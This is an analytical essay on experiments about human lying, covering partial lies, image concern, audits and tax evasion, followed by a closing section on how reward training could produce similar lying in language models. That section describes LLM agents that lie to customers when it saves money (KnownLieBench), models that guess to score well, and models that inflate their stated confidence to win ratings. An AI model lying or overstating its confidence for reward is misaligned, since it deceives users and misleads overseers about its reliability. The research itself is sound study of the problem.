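A liar may prefer a believable claim for two reasons. An unlikely claim may make her look dishonest, which she may mind even if it has no other consequences. It may also reduce her gain by leading somebody to check it, refuse to pay or punish her. The second reason would matter even to someone with no conscience and no interest in what others think of her.

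### When the best number is rare

In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel measure the size of a lie by distance, by money and by how unlikely the claimed outcome was before the draw. By the third measure, falsely claiming a ten is a bigger lie when a ten comes up once in 100 draws than when it comes up once in ten.

A claim looks suspicious when liars make up a large share of the people who make it. When the top number is rare, very few people can report it honestly, so liars can easily make up a large share of those who do report it. Rarity alone doesn't make a claim suspicious. If 100 numbers are equally likely, a three is as rare as a 100, but few people would lie to report a three.

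The earlier example, with an image weight of 4 and fixed costs spread evenly between 0 and 10.77 francs, shows what should happen. With a fair die, 10% of people falsely claim a five. Suppose that a five now has a 1% chance and the other five amounts have a 19.8% chance each. If 10% of people still falsely claimed a five, only one five in eleven would be true. Suspicion would then cost a liar 3.64 francs and leave her with 1.36, so she would do better to claim a four. Solving the model again gives:

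| | Fair die | Five has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People who falsely claim 5 | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| People who falsely claim 4 | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| People who falsely claim 3 | 0% | 0.8% |
| All liars | 12.4% | 10.1% |

Lying becomes slightly rarer, but partial lies become nearly four times as common.

Gneezy and colleagues tested this prediction by making the top number less likely, and partial lying increased. The model also predicts that liars will report a wider range of numbers, as they do in the table. Fries notes that the results agreed with this prediction.

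Experimenters who can't see the draws, as in Zurich, have to estimate partial lying from how much more often people report a number than they would if everyone were honest. Making the top number rarer changes that honest rate. If a ten has a 1% chance and the other nine numbers are equally likely, honest people would report each of those nine 11% of the time, compared with 10% when all ten numbers are equally likely.

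Making a ten rarer could slightly increase partial lying even if suspicion played no part. If liars stopped short of the maximum only because larger lies felt worse, the change would affect lying only through the numbers people saw. Anyone who sees an eight or less can tell a partial lie, and cutting the chance of a ten from 10% to 1% raises the share of such people from 80% to about 88%. Partial lying would then rise by only about a tenth, whereas in the image example it becomes nearly four times as common.

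An experimenter could also make the top number rare by using 100 equally likely numbers, but the test would be less clean because neighbouring numbers would pay almost the same. Claiming a 95 instead of a 100 might give up very little money, so even a slight concern for appearances could produce a partial lie. The excess would also be harder to measure. With 200 honest participants, each number would come up twice on average, but by chance some would come up four or five times and others not at all. Adding up the surpluses number by number would make about 27% of these honest people appear to have lied, so the experimenter would have to measure the excess over a block of neighbouring numbers.

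### When more people are able to lie

A winning claim can also lose credibility because more people could fake it. *Lying opportunities and incentives to lie* (Feess and Kerzenmacher, 2018) varied how many people could fake a win while holding the chance of winning constant.

The experimenters recruited participants online and paid each of them 30 cents, plus another 30 cents for winning a lottery. One in four won. Winners received a winning code and typed it in to collect the extra money. Losers received a losing code, but some also received the winning code and could enter it instead. A loser had a 90% chance of receiving the winning code in one version of the experiment and a 50% chance in the other. Everyone knew the odds. Winners never saw the losing code, so they could not pretend to have lost. The experimenters could not tell which of the people who entered the winning code had really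 won.

Feess and Kerzenmacher recruited 320 people for the 90% version and 576 for the 50% version, so that about 216 losers in each would be able to lie. Of the losers who could lie, 38.0% did so in the 90% version and 50.5% in the 50% version. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

The image model predicts this direction. In the 50% version, about 57% of winning claims were true. If the losers who could lie in the 90% version had lied as often as those in the 50% version, only 42% of winning claims would have been true. They lied less often, so about 49% were true.

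Several other explanations make different predictions. If people avoid lying only because they dislike doing it, the number of other people who could tell the same lie should make no difference. If people treat other people's lies as permission, more opportunities should mean more lying. Feess and Kerzenmacher were mainly interested in loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who plans to lie if she can is more confident of getting the money when she has a 90% chance of being able to lie. Telling the truth would then feel like a bigger loss, so she should be more willing to lie. Instead, people lied less when they were more likely to have the opportunity.

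Participants might also have lied less in the 90% version to save the experimenters money, since they could expect more people to collect the bonus. Feess and Kerzenmacher reply that this motive would make people lie less when winning is more likely, but other experiments find that they lie more.

A safeguard that removes some opportunities to lie makes people more willing to use the ones that remain, but it can still be worth having. By the figures above, cutting the chance of having an opportunity to lie from 90% to 50% reduced the number of lies by about 26%. The reduction would have been 44% if people had kept lying at the same rate when they could.

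In all these experiments, a suspicious claim paid as much as an innocent one. Participants who avoided suspicious claims were giving up money to look honest, unless they doubted that the experimenters would pay.

### Claims that somebody may check

Gain can produce a partial lie with no moral cost at all. Suppose that the truth is 0 and a person can claim any amount *x* up to 10. The claim pays *x*, but there is a chance of x/20 that a check exposes it, and then she gets nothing and pays a fine of 10. Her expected earnings are

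(1 − x/20) × x − (x/20) × 10 = x/2 − x²/20

| Claim | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and a fine of 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | **1.25** | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Checks, no fine | 0 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 4.20 | 4.80 | **5.00** |
| No checks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | **10** |

With the fine, her best claim is 5, and a claim of 10 is worth no more to her than the truth. Without the fine, her best claim is 10, even though a check would expose it half the time. For a fine of *f*, her best claim is 10 − f/2, so with a fine of 20, telling the truth is her best choice.

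The partial lie is best only because larger claims are more likely to be checked. If the chance of a check were 25% for every false claim, falsely claiming *x* would be worth 0.75*x* − 2.5, which is highest at 10. A check that is equally likely whatever she claims works like a fixed cost of lying, because it can stop her from lying but can't lead her to tell a smaller lie.

A smaller lie can be the best one even without a fine. If the chance of exposure were x/10 instead of x/20, her expected payment would be x − x²/10, and her best claim would be 5 even if exposure meant losing only the payment. A salesperson is in this position when she exaggerates a little less because customers walk away from absurd claims.

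The best claim to make depends on whether people check claims or just disbelieve them. If the truth is 10 and people check, an honest person has no reason to claim less, because the check would confirm it. But if people refuse a claim of x with probability x/10, whether or not it is true, she does best to claim 5. People who find high claims implausible can therefore restrain liars but also lead honest people to understate the truth.

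Someone who lies for gain can make the same reports as someone who dislikes large lies. In the example, the expected loss from checks is x/2 + x²/20, which rises faster and faster as the lie grows, as does the size cost in the Dufwenbergs' example. An experimenter has to change the checks to tell the two kinds of people apart.

### Lies that a card can expose

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, built a game in which some lies are riskier than others. A project manager sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and tells an investor, truthfully or not, how many stars there are. The investor decides whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then reveals one of the cards to both players. If she invested, a star brings her 300 tokens and a blank card leaves her with 30. The manager earns 230 tokens if she invests and 30 if she does not, whichever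 card comes up.

If a manager announces three stars and the card is blank, the investor knows the manager lied. If a manager falsely announces two stars, the investor can't detect the lie from the card, because a true claim of two stars could produce either a star or a blank. Tergiman and Villeval call this kind of lie deniable.

They ran 27 rounds in Lyon with 42 managers who met a randomly chosen investor in each round and 39 who kept the same investor throughout. The last two columns show how often managers who held the given number of stars told each lie:

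| Stars held | Stars announced | Chance that the card exposes the lie | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 34.6% | 16.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 40.5% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 44.4% | 46.3% |

Managers who kept the same investor almost stopped telling the lies that a card was likely to expose. They had good reason to, because investors in fixed pairs invested in only 16.0% of the rounds after an exposed lie, compared with 63.0% of the rounds after a blank card with no exposed lie. At 200 tokens per investment, that gap is worth about 94 tokens to the manager in the next round alone. When partners changed, the figures were 53.5% and 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

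In fixed pairs, managers with one star announced two 46.3% of the time, while managers with two stars announced three only 16.3% of the time. Both lies add one star, so the size of the lie explains little of the difference. Managers with two stars who announce three risk exposure, and they also gain less from lying, because announcing two is often enough to attract the money.

Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people who keep facing the same investor replace detectable lies with deniable ones. Their evidence for individuals fits this conclusion. Among managers who lied at least once, 47.4% told only deniable lies in fixed pairs, against 8.6% where partners changed. The totals suggest that reputation had a more favourable effect, with truth replacing detectable lies overall. Among managers with one star, the detectable lie of announcing three was 23 percentage points less common in fixed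 pairs and truthful announcements were 22 points more common, while the deniable lie of announcing two hardly changed.

(The working paper also reports that managers in fixed pairs who kept to deniable lies earned more than the others. But it gives average earnings of 279 tokens for a three-star announcement, when a manager could earn at most 230 in a round, so the earnings figures are hard to rely on.)

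Investors punished proven lies much more than suspected ones. A manager who announces two or three stars in nearly every round is probably lying, since honest managers would do so only half the time. Yet Tergiman and Villeval found no clear sign that investors withheld money from managers whose announcements were too good to be likely, although they did become less willing to invest after a two-star announcement as the game went on. A manager who cares only about money can ignore suspicion that doesn't affect investment. Under the image models, though, a manager who cares about her image is worse off when a lie makes her look probably dishonest, even if investors don't act on their suspicion.

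Some of the restraint may still have come from the wish to look honest. Managers with changing investors had little to fear from exposure and earned more on average by announcing three stars, yet those with no stars announced two stars more often than three. They may have disliked knowing that the investor would find them out, or they may have thought that three stars sounded too good to be true.

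### What people tell the tax office

Tax offices check some kinds of claim much more closely than others. In Denmark, employers and banks report most income to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the taxpayer's. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority audited thoroughly. The study found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that others had reported and on 37% of the income that only they reported.

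That difference could partly reflect the kind of people who have income that nobody else reports. The next stage of the experiment avoids this problem because the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. The letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues report that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. People who had been audited also declared more the following year. The wish to look honest would not easily explain why the stated odds mattered, since the letters changed the risk but not the meaning of a false declaration.

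The threat of a check on a small church tax in Bavaria depended on the amount paid. Members of the Protestant church owe between 5 and 100 euros a year, depending on income, and work out the sum themselves. The church has the right to compare their payments with their income tax records but had never done so. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) linked the two sets of records and found that about 20% of members paid at least what they owed. Most of the other 80% paid nothing.

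The church then sent different letters to almost 40,000 people. Some letters announced a fixed chance of a check, up to 50%. Another letter announced a 50% chance for anyone who paid less than a certain amount and no check for anyone who paid more. This letter had much stronger effects on people who had previously underpaid.

An invented case shows why it might. Suppose that a woman owes 50 euros, cares only about money and would have to pay the rest if a check caught her, with no fine. The table shows what she can expect to pay in total:

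| She pays at first | 0 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a check for everyone | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 50% chance of a check below 10 euros, none from 10 up | 25 | 10 | 50 |

She pays nothing and takes the risk under the fixed chance, but pays exactly 10 euros under the threshold because that modest payment removes the risk entirely. She is still evading most of the tax, so a rule that makes people pay more can also let them work out how much they can safely withhold.

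In tax reporting, fear of an investigation may be hard to separate from concern for image. Fries suggests that a taxpayer may avoid any statement that a cheat could also have made, in order to avoid an investigation, and treats this as a case where people mind being suspected of a lie. But such a taxpayer may mind only the investigation that suspicion brings.

### When the checks are gone

Removing the checks separates the two reasons. Suppose that a false claim of *j* has a chance d(j) of exposure. An exposed liar gets nothing, pays the fine *f* and loses the full image weight α, because everyone now knows that she lied. A liar who escapes is paid *j* but still falls under suspicion. The lie is then worth

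[1 − d(j)] × [j − α × (1 − ρ(j))] − d(j) × (f + α) − t

where ρ(j) is the credibility of claims that no check has exposed. If nobody checks anything, d(j) is zero for every claim and the expression reduces to the image model's value of a lie, j − t − α × [1 − ρ(j)].

For someone who doesn't care about her image, α is zero and only j − t is left, so the best lie is the maximum. Someone who does care still has a reason to claim less. She may have more reason than before, because the checks removed false high claims, and without them an unchallenged high claim is less credible.

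If every claim is checked and the check doesn't affect payment, small and large lies are exposed equally. A smaller lie then does nothing for the liar's image, so she tells either the truth or the maximal lie. Removing the check should therefore make partial lies more common. Gneezy and colleagues found this pattern in their observed and unobserved games, and in Zurich students still claimed fours despite the sealed envelopes. Neither result fits the idea that people tell partial lies only to avoid a check.

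Behavior under the church tax looks more like the pursuit of gain, since without checks most people who underpaid gave nothing at all. But the comparison may not be fair, because members did not have to declare their income. Someone who ignored the letter had told no explicit lie and could seem to have forgotten it. A small payment might even look worse, because it shows that she read the letter and chose the amount.

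People may also bring habits into the laboratory. Someone who has learned that inflated claims are questioned at work or at the tax office may keep making modest ones where nobody can question them, even if she cares little about looking honest. If habit were the whole explanation, partial lying should fade as people learned that every claim was paid. The pooled studies show little sign of this within a session, since average reports did not change with repetition.

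## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Several explanations can fit the same die-roll reports, so to tell them apart, economists have to change the experiment and see how people respond. Abeler and colleagues did this most systematically. They modeled a long list of possible motives, worked out where the models' predictions differ, and ran four tests with 1,610 participants.

In the simplest version, a participant drew a chip in private and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The experimenters paid her whatever she reported, so anyone who drew £4 could gain £6 by lying. With only two possible reports, there are no partial lies, which makes it easier to see what affects whether people lie at all.

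The first test changed the chance of drawing £10, the second changed people's beliefs about how many others would claim it, and the third changed whether the experimenters could find out what a participant had drawn. The fourth looked for people who reported less than they had drawn when the experimenters could check.

| | £10 becomes more likely | People expect more claims of £10 | Experimenters can recover the draw | Downward lies when observed |
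|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost alone, fixed or growing with size | No change | No change | No change | None |
| Lying cost and a wish to do as others do | More lying | More lying | No change | Possible |
| Image concern alone | Much more lying | Less lying | Less lying | None |
| Lying cost and image concern | More lying | Less lying | Less lying | None |
| **Result** | More lying | No significant change | Less lying | None |

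### Better odds, more lies

Among people who drew £4, an estimated 39% lied when 10% of the chips were worth £10, and an estimated 67% lied when 60% were.

A lying cost alone cannot produce this difference. The lie is the same in both versions and gains the same £6, so a person who finds it too unpleasant at one set of odds should find it too unpleasant at the other. That holds whether the cost is fixed or grows with the size of the lie. The wish to look honest explains the increase, because a claim of £10 looks less suspicious when most people really draw £10.

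So does loss aversion, but the lottery experiment that Feess and Kerzenmacher ran to separate the two favoured reputation.

Image concern without a lying cost fails because it predicts too much lying at the higher odds. If everyone minded suspicion equally, an image weight of £7.70 would make 39% of the low-drawers lie at the lower odds. At the higher odds, no more than 40% of £10 claims can be false. With the same image weight, suspicion would therefore cost a liar at most £3.10, and everyone would lie to gain £6. But a third of the low-drawers told the truth at those odds.

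Letting the weights differ between people doesn't help. If people don't mind lying itself, what they claim doesn't depend on what they drew. At the higher odds, 60% of £10 claims would then be true but only 40% of £4 claims. Claiming £10 would pay more and be more believable, so nobody would have a reason to claim £4.

### A model with both motives

Abeler and colleagues calibrated a model in which every lie costs £3 and image weights are spread evenly between 0 and £12. (Khalmetski and Sliwka did the reverse, with fixed costs that differ and one image weight for everybody.) A person who drew £4 gains £6 by lying, pays the £3 and loses α × [1 − ρ] to suspicion, where ρ is the credibility of a £10 claim. She lies if

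α × [1 − ρ] < 3

Since the weights are spread evenly up to 12, the share of low-drawers who lie is 3 / (12 × [1 − ρ]).

At the lower odds, the solution is that a third of the 90 low-drawers lie, which is 30 people. Another 10 claim £10 truthfully, so three quarters of the claims are false, and 3 / (12 × 0.75) gives a third. At the higher odds, 75% of the 40 low-drawers lie, which is again 30 people. Another 60 claim £10 truthfully, so a third of the claims are false, and 3 / (12 × 1/3) gives 75%.

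| | 10% chance of £10 | 60% chance of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-drawers who lie, model | 33% | 75% |
| Low-drawers who lie, experiment | 39% | 67% |
| All participants who claim £10, model | 40% | 90% |
| All participants who claim £10, experiment | 45% | 87% |

A model with two adjustable numbers ought to match two shares, so this agreement is weak evidence. The other tests are more demanding.

### Beliefs about other people

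To change beliefs without changing anything else, Abeler and colleagues used anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards numbers they have just been thinking about. As a result, one group expected 41% of participants to claim £10 and the other 62%. But 55% of the first group claimed £10 themselves and 49% of the second did, a difference that could easily be chance.

The small fall is in the direction that image concern predicts, but Abeler and colleagues' sample was too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Even if each of these groups had contained a sixth of the 1,610 participants, the margin of error on the difference would have been more than eight percentage points.

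The calibrated model predicts only a small effect. Suppose that the chance of drawing £10 is 10%. Someone who expects 41% of people to claim £10 should think that 76% of those claims are false, and someone who expects 62% should think that 84% are. The model predicts that 33% of people with low draws lie under the first expectation and 30% under the second, so claims of £10 fall by only three percentage points. The null result therefore doesn't count for or against image concern, but it does count against strong imitation, which would have increased claims of £10.

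### When the experimenter can look up the draw

The third and most direct test varies whether the researchers can discover a lie. If people avoid lying only because lying is unpleasant, this should make no difference. Abeler and colleagues found that people reported lower numbers when the researchers could recover the true draw. Fear of punishment is an unlikely reason for the difference, because payment was arranged so that nobody could link a report to a person.

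In the same observed setting, nobody reported a number below the one they had drawn. Explanations that involve only lying costs and suspicion of lying all fit this result, so it doesn't help to choose between them. But it counts against the idea that people dislike taking a large sum or want to earn about as much as everyone else, because either motive should lead some people with high draws to give up money by reporting a lower number.

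Two kinds of model fit the results of all four tests, and both combine a lying cost with a concern for reputation. They correspond to the lie account and to the character account that Fries develops, and the tests can't distinguish between them.

Gneezy and colleagues had independently made the same comparison. Their participants reported a number from one to ten and received that many euros. In the unobserved version, participants drew a numbered piece of paper in private, while in the observed version the computer made the draw. Reports averaged 7.81 in the unobserved version and 7.02 in the observed one. Honest reports would average 5.5, so observation reduced the average overstatement by about a third.

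Reports of nine fell proportionally more, from 22% of reports in the unobserved version to 14% in the observed one. Honest people would report a nine 10% of the time, so the surplus over the honest rate shrank from 12 percentage points to 4.

Applying the calibrated model to this game is a fairer test of it, since the players, the currency and the scale are all different. A lie that the experimenter can see costs the full image weight, so someone who saw *i* lies only if

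10 − 3 − α > i

Half of those who saw a one should lie, a quarter of those who saw a four, and nobody who saw a seven or more. In the unobserved version, liars spread out, with those who mind suspicion more claiming lower numbers. Treating a euro as a pound and solving for the credibility of each number gives:

| | Unobserved, model | Unobserved, experiment | Observed, model | Observed, experiment |
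|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average report | 7.7 | 7.81 | 6.8 | 7.02 |
| Reports of nine | 17% | 22% | 10% | 14% |

The averages are surprisingly close. The model also implies that observation reduces the share of people who lie from 33% to about 18%, but the share of tens only from 29% to 28%, because most of the lies it prevents are partial ones.

The model also wrongly predicts that nobody in the unobserved version will report a one, because anyone who saw a one could claim a five or a six without arousing much suspicion and come out ahead even after subtracting the fixed cost of 3. Real participants do report the lowest numbers. The obvious fix is to let the fixed cost differ between people, as the executives' announcements in Zurich suggest it does, but this adds a third adjustable number to the model.

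### Observed liars who still hold back

More seriously, the calibrated model wrongly predicts that people who lie when the experimenter can find out will all claim the maximum, since a small lie then looks no better than a large one. About 40% of these liars in Abeler and colleagues' experiment claimed less, as did about a quarter in the two versions of Gneezy and colleagues' game that used numbers.

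Some partial lies could be mistakes, but error can't account for many of those in Abeler and colleagues' observed version, where nobody reported too little. People who misread a screen, press the wrong key or forget what they saw should err in both directions, and a person who enters numbers at random will often enter one that is too low.

If the cost of lying rose steeply with the size of the lie, people would stop short of the maximum no matter who was watching. Gneezy and colleagues' observed games gave mixed evidence for such a cost. Liars held back less in the Words version, but in the Numbers version their claims were unrelated to what they had seen.

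People with a steep cost would also rarely lie under observation. The person in the Dufwenbergs' example gains at most about 1.13 from any lie, so she would lie only if her image weight were below that. In the calibration, fewer than one person in ten has a weight that low. With a gentler cost, more people would be willing to lie, but they could also tell bigger lies.

*Honest Lies* offers other evidence against the explanation that people dislike the maximal lie itself. Participants first stated how likely each outcome of a die roll was, then rolled the die and reported the result. They earned more when their forecast matched their report. Someone who planned to cheat could have predicted one number with certainty and then claimed to have rolled it, but that would have looked blatantly dishonest. 95% of participants gave up money to look honest, while only 44% showed a preference for honesty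 itself. Once their forecasts looked honest, people cheated as much as they could, which is hard to explain if most people object mainly to large lies.

The self-image explanation also has trouble with this result, because people know what they saw whether or not a computer stores it. It could account for the third of the surplus nines that remained under observation, but not the two thirds that disappeared, unless a record of the draw makes it harder for people to deceive themselves.

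A liar may also not want to look greedy. Lying when the experimenter can check is much like openly taking extra money. A few of the Zurich students took less than the maximum even when they could choose their payment, so part of the restraint among observed liars may be unrelated to lying. The absence of downward lies doesn't rule this out, because a person may feel entitled to what she drew and greedy only for claiming more.

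Some participants may also not have thought they were being observed. Neither study's instructions said explicitly that the experimenters could look up the draw afterwards. Participants who doubted this, or preferred not to think about it, still had a reason to make a less suspicious claim, which was to look honest.

### Telling participants that the computer keeps the number

Crede and von Bieberstein (2020), in *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, tried to remove this doubt. They tested 140 students in Paderborn, using the Zurich payments in euros. In the control group, 56 students rolled an ordinary die in private. The other 84 read that the computer would store their result but that nobody would check it before paying them, and then clicked a button to roll a digital die.

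| Euros claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private die | 16.1% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Digital die, stored result | 16.7% | 20.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The private rolls produced the familiar surplus of fours and fives. With the digital die, the reports looked honest, and the stored results confirmed that nearly all of them were. Of the 84 students, 78 reported their first roll correctly. Three reported too much, and only one of those claimed the maximum. The other three reported too little, but two of them had entered their second roll, so they had probably mixed up the numbers.

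Crede and von Bieberstein conclude that both partial and maximal lies disappear once people know that the experimenter can check. (They also write that partial lying had disappeared in the two earlier studies, which is wrong, since a good share of the observed liars in both claimed less than the maximum.) If their conclusion is right, doubt about being observed explains the remaining partial lies and most of the remaining maximal ones.

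They see the result as a success for the Dufwenbergs' model, in which the cost of lying rises linearly with the size of the lie when the audience knows the truth. With a θ of 3, the value that fits the private rolls in Zurich, the model predicts complete honesty with the digital die.

But the calibrated model of Abeler and colleagues predicts nearly the same thing. With at most 5 euros to gain and a fixed cost of 3, an observed lie is worth telling only for someone who rolled a zero and has an image weight below 2, or rolled a one and has a weight below 1. The model puts about 4% of participants in these groups, which would be three or four of the 84 students, and three overreported. Gneezy and colleagues' participants could gain up to 9 euros, which may be why more of them lied under observation, but this explanation requires people to respond to the stakes, and the pooled data show little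 sign that they do. The model also predicts that 27% of students with the private die would claim a five and 20% a four. That is less lying than there was, although 56 students are too few to draw strong conclusions from the gap.

The two groups also differed in both the kind of die they used and what they had read, and no third group used the digital die without reading the sentence about storage. The earlier studies had different students, stakes and instructions, which complicates comparison. Telling students that a computer will store their answers may also sound like a warning. Crede and von Bieberstein acknowledge that students may have feared losing their payment, having to explain themselves or being left out of future experiments. Unlike Abeler and colleagues, they didn't make payments anonymous, so fear of consequences may explain part of the effect they attribute to reputation.

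Observation also seems to matter a great deal online. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compares a game in which participants made the random draw on their screens with one in which they first chose a colour in their minds and then drew a colour from ten boxes. Individual lies cannot be detected in the second game, because only the participant knows which colour they chose. Observability had a particularly strong effect, and according to the paper, online games with a visible draw are more likely to show no significant difference between treatments. If observation stops most people from lying, researchers who record every draw will have few lies with which to test these theories.

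### An audience that doesn't know who lied

In the experiments so far, an observer could learn two things: what a person drew and who made the report. *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) varied both. People cheated less when the draw was more observable, but making the reports more anonymous did not change the average report.

The first result repeats what the earlier studies found. The second is hard to reconcile with any model in which people protect their reputation with the experimenter. If nobody can connect a claim with the person who made it, a suspicious claim can't damage her reputation, so concern for image should no longer matter. On a scale from one to ten, only the fixed cost of 3 would then discourage lying in the calibrated model. Everyone who saw a six or less would claim a ten, and the average report would rise from 7.7 to 9.4, a change that would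 be easy to detect.

Opposite changes, such as more maximal lies and fewer partial ones, could cancel out in the average, but only if some people became more honest when anonymous. More likely, most of the concern for appearances remains when people are anonymous. Some participants may not trust the procedure. Others may care how the group looks, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggested about the sealed envelopes in Zurich.

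Self-image alone doesn't explain the combination, because a real observer changes behaviour. Bašić and Quercia found that people reported lower outcomes when another person watched them, but not when they saw their own face. Crede and von Bieberstein cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2018) in which people cheated more when they dealt with a machine than with a person.

Abeler and colleagues' participants lied less when the experimenters could recover their draws, even though nobody could tell whose draws they were. People seem to mind if someone can see that a lie was told, even when that person will never know who told it. The image term in the formula can describe this if α represents a dislike of making a report that looks false, rather than a fear for one's reputation. The term would then be closer to the inner cost of lying than the word "reputation" suggests.

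## How training could produce each mechanism in an AI system

The human models treat lying costs as something people feel, but their predictions are only about how reports vary with the money, the truth and the audience, so the same predictions could hold for a language model. A language model has an analogue of a mechanism if its reports depend on the same variable in the same way, whether or not it feels anything. For example, a language model with an analogue of the fixed cost would lie only when the gain exceeded some threshold, and the threshold would be the same for small and large lies.

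Language models also make many false statements by mistake, so researchers need a definition of lying that excludes mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. The model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. If the model later denies the refund, the denial counts as a lie only if its first answer was correct.

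### Training by reward

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question and draws its answer from them. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of text. Then they have it answer many questions several times each and give every answer a score, called the reward. They adjust the model to make answers with above-average scores more probable. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Training with scores based on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

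The reward takes the place of the money in the formula, but it affects behavior at a different time. A student in Zurich read what each report would pay and then chose one, whereas a reward changes the model's probabilities during training. The model keeps those probabilities afterwards, when nobody is scoring its answers.

### An equal penalty for any false answer

An obvious way to produce an analogue of the fixed cost is to subtract the same amount for every false answer, however far it is from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce when they lack the right information. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, so a model that always guesses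 outscores one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this right-or-wrong scoring.

They propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is *k* points and an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − k × (1 − p)

This is more than the zero points for "I don't know" when *p* is above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

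A wrong date loses *k* points whether it is a day or six months off. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of errors, which makes it resemble a fixed cost. Suppose a model can earn one point by giving the right answer or *g* points by pleasing a customer with a false one. If the scorer detects every falsehood, the lie is worth *g* − *k*, so it beats the truth only when *g* is above 1 + *k*, a threshold that is the same for every lie.

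Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested how much the scoring matters. They trained the same models with two rewards. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the second gave it 0. These are the averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that could consult retrieved documents:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
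|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| After training, "I don't know" scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| After training, "I don't know" scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Both rewards deducted a point for a wrong answer, so the penalty alone had little effect. It sharply reduced falsehoods only when the model lost fewer points for an honest alternative. The model then correctly answered 70% of the questions it attempted, compared with 52% under the first reward, though it gave fewer right answers in total.

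The wrong answers in this experiment were mostly guesses, and a penalty that discourages guessing may not discourage lying. The KnownLieBench experiments measure lying more directly, because they count only falsehoods that contradict the model's earlier answers. Fine-tuning a model on dialogues selected for honesty significantly reduced its lying when a lie would save the company money. Fine-tuning for the company's interests did not significantly increase lying. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made lies more successful in conversations where the model had no incentive to lie, but it did not make the model lie more often when it had an incentive. How often a model lies and how well its lies work can evidently change separately.

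A model that lies less often does not necessarily have a fixed cost of lying, because a model with such a cost would still lie when the gain was large enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that rewards like those Wei and colleagues used give the model a single attitude to risk, so it can't adapt when one user wants caution and another wants a best guess. Its remedy is to train the model on questions that state the required confidence. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier, but their model's behaviour did not change with the confidence required. A model can therefore learn to make fewer false statements without learning to respond to what is at stake.

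### Penalties that grow with the error

An analogue of the size cost requires a reward that falls further as the falsehood grows. Confidence is a convenient case, because the distance between a stated probability and the true one is easy to measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer together with the probability, *q*, that the answer is right. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out as

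p² − (q − p)²

The second term is the same as Kartik's example of a size cost, (j − i)², with *p* as the true value and *q* as the report. Overstating the probability by 10 percentage points makes this term 0.01, and overstating it by 20 points makes it four times as large.

The model does best to state the true probability unless something else rewards confidence. Suppose that users like confident answers and their ratings add 0.3 × q to the reward. The best claim is then p + 0.15, up to a maximum of 100%:

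| True chance of being right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Claims rise with the truth and bunch at the top, as in Kartik's model. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) derives this kind of inflation, with a formula for its size, from a quadratic score combined with a gain from higher claims. An experimenter could easily recognise the pattern because claims would move with the truth, whereas in the observed games of Gneezy and colleagues, liars' claims were almost unrelated to what they had seen.

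The shape of the penalty matters as much as it does for people. If the penalty were the gap between *q* and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), the model would do best to claim 100% whenever *p* was above one half. A penalty can also be too steep. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the quadratic one, an answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average when the model states that chance honestly, but an answer sure to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it a probability of zero. Training could therefore favour deliberately wrong answers that the model labels as wrong. Damani and colleagues show that the quadratic score avoids this problem.

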